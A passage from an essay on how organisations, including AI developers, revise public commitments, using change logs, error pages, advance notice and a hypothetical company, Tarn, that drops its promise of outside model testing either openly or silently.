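An escape clause can also become irrelevant if the organisation has a general power to revise its policy. Anthropic's old policy had a clause about reckless rivals, but the company rewrote the policy without having to invoke the clause. To prevent this, Tarn would have to say how it could change the clause, for example only after ninety days' notice and never for a model already in testing.

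### Leaving a record

The car dealers' case shows how an organisation can mislead readers by leaving a published text out of date. The Department of Labor's 1970 regulation said that service advisors were entitled to overtime. The department took the opposite view in a 1978 letter and a 1987 staff handbook. In the handbook, it promised to revise the regulation "as soon as is practicable", but it didn't formally propose a revision until 2008. For three decades, anyone who read only the regulation would have misunderstood the department's position.

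The 2011 rule caused further confusion because it restored the old position but left out the sentence that had stated it, apparently because of a drafting mistake. A dated change log next to the text would have prevented the first misunderstanding and might have caught the second. Anthropic keeps such a log for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is how outsiders know that the company narrowed its promise about insider theft.

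However, the organisation writes its own change log, so it can describe a weaker rule as a clarification or list one important change among thirty corrections of punctuation. Readers can detect this only if they also have the complete old versions.

Some organisations go further and publish their mistakes. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, has a page listing its errors. One is that in 2007 its founders promoted GiveWell in online comments without properly disclosing who they were. A new donor might otherwise never have heard of the episode. Donors can use a list like this to see what sort of mistakes the organisation makes and how long it takes to notice them.

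An organisation that publishes a list of its mistakes could fill it with small, old or flattering ones. Donors should look for mistakes that harmed other people and mistakes that outsiders found first. They should not compare organisations by the number of entries, because a short list may mean good work or poor record-keeping.

An organisation can also announce a change before it needs to use it. When the FDA brought e-cigarettes under its rules for new tobacco products in 2016, it delayed enforcement for two to three years so that manufacturers could apply for permission. Advance notice reduces the harm to people who relied on the old position. It is also some evidence of good faith, because the organisation accepts criticism now for a change it might never use.

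Early notice can also serve the organisation. Tarn could withdraw its promise in a quiet month, then dismiss criticism as old news when it later releases an untested model. Rewriting a promise early can also avoid the conditions attached to an escape clause, as Anthropic's rewrite did. The date of the announcement is therefore less informative than what people could still do in response. Six months' notice doesn't help the chemist recover the job she declined if she has already moved house.

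Independent trackers make it harder to change a policy quietly. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, monitors AI companies' policy pages for changes, and Williams and Freund compared successive versions of Anthropic's policy. Trackers work best on published text, so a company that expects this scrutiny can make its most attractive promises in interviews and private conversations, where much of the dispute over Anthropic began.

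### What critics can do

Critics can start by saying which of the four complaints about a reversal they are making, since "Tarn has made a U-turn" could mean any of them. The directors can answer each complaint with evidence. If the critics don't choose one, the directors will answer the easiest, and each side will think the other has missed the point.

It also helps to judge the decision separately from how openly the company disclosed it. Suppose critics would impose a penalty of 60 on Tarn for breaking its testing promise, whether Tarn announces the breach or outsiders discover it. If outsiders have an even chance of discovering a hidden breach, hiding it carries an expected penalty of 30, so the directors will keep quiet.

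Critics could halve the penalty for companies that confess, but this would also make breaking promises cheaper. A better approach is to leave the penalty for the breach at 60 and add a further one for hiding it. If q is the chance of discovery, the extra penalty must be at least

60 × (1 − q) / q

for disclosure to cost no more than silence. With an even chance of discovery, that is another 60. With a one-in-four chance it is 180, which may be more than critics can impose. If trackers raise the chance to three in four, an extra 20 is enough. Critics who can't make their censure any harsher may therefore achieve more by helping to watch for changes.

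Mowshowitz came close to making this separation when he welcomed Anthropic's openness about its new policy but still criticised the company for withdrawing its commitment. A critic who only criticises the withdrawal teaches the company that it gets no credit for being open.

Critics can also say in advance what would satisfy them. If someone writes that Tarn could justify dropping the tests by publishing the results of earlier ones, the directors know what to publish, and readers can see whether the critic accepts it. Critics can abuse this by asking for evidence that nobody could obtain, or by replacing each condition with a new one once the company meets it. A dated log of their edits, like the one Conjecture's critics kept, lets readers see whether they have changed their conditions.

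### Tarn drops its testing promise

Suppose outside testers have examined six of Tarn's models. They reported dozens of problems, but Tarn's own staff had already found all the serious ones. When the directors made the promise, they believed outside testers would catch dangers that staff had missed.

In one version of the story, the directors notice this and announce on 1 March that the testing rule was a commitment and that they are withdrawing it. They publish the six reports and the minutes of their vote. The rule will still apply to the model due in June, but from September Tarn will sell models without outside testing. Employees who joined because of the rule can leave with six months' pay.

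A critic could still think the decision is wrong, because six models is a small sample. Even if outside testers found a serious new danger in 39 per cent of models on average, they would find none in a set of six about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The critic could reasonably ask Tarn to keep sending some models to outside testers as a check.

The critic could also say that Tarn broke its promise, since the promise had no escape clause and the customers never agreed to release the company. A fair critic would acknowledge that the offer to employees repairs some of the damage. But little here supports an accusation of dishonesty.

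In the other version, nobody at Tarn compares the six reports. In June the directors delete the testing rule from the website, and two days later they start selling a new model that no outsider has seen. A tracker detects the deletion and a journalist calls. The directors then read the reports and publish them nine days after sales begin, with a statement that outside testing had proved unnecessary. Leaked minutes show that they set the launch date in March and did not discuss the value of testing until the journalist called.

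| Complaint | Announced in March | Dropped silently in June |
|---|---|---|
| The new policy is wrong | Six reports give it modest support | The same six reports give it the same support |
| The promise was overconfident | Fair, if the directors had never checked what outsiders would add | Equally fair |
| Tarn broke its promise | Yes, with notice and an offer to employees who relied on it | Yes, without either |
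| The stated reason is false | Little sign of it | Strong evidence, because the directors found the reason after the sale |

Anyone who thought in March that outside testing was worth keeping should think so just as strongly in June, because anger at the directors' silence is not evidence about the tests. Likewise, if the reports eventually persuade everyone that the tests were useless, the directors will have been right by luck, and the fact that they broke their promise without saying so will still be a reason to distrust their next one.

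If Tarn were an agency under American administrative law, the March announcement would probably pass, because it acknowledges the change, explains the contradicted facts and considers people's reliance on the old position. The June deletion would fail on all three, and the later statement would not change that.

California's rule on modifications might allow both. Tarn is probably too small for the law to cover, but suppose it were large enough and the deleted line were part of its framework. The directors changed the framework before the sale, so the sale did not violate the text then in force. They put the new version online at once and published a justification eleven days later, within the 30-day limit. They would be at more risk from the ban on misleading statements, particularly if their recruiters were still describing the old rule.

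### Which practices researchers have tested

Researchers have tested few of these practices for their effect on belief updating. The best evidence for publishing forecasts as probabilities and scoring them comes from the Good Judgment Project, although its randomised experiment tested training rather than scoring.

Experiments that asked people how they reached a decision have had mixed results. Research on failing products offers indirect evidence about conditions stated in advance. Outside stopping rules worked better than the executives' own, so conditions a company sets for itself may restrain it less than conditions somebody else enforces. Explaining a reversal can soften an audience's judgement of it, but the experiments showing this did not measure whether the person who reversed became better at learning from evidence.

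Apparently no one has run such a test of labels, change logs, lists of mistakes, advance notice, policy trackers, the two state laws or the advice to critics. The argument for these practices is that they help outsiders tell an honest update from a broken promise, which should let them punish only the broken promise. But the practices could also discourage updating. A dated log gives hostile readers a list of reversals, and directors who know this may revise less often.

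Comparing developers just above the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it would show little, because too few companies are near the threshold. It would be easier to recruit a few hundred forecasters, have a random half publish a dated reason for every revision, and see whether they revise sooner and more accurately than the others.
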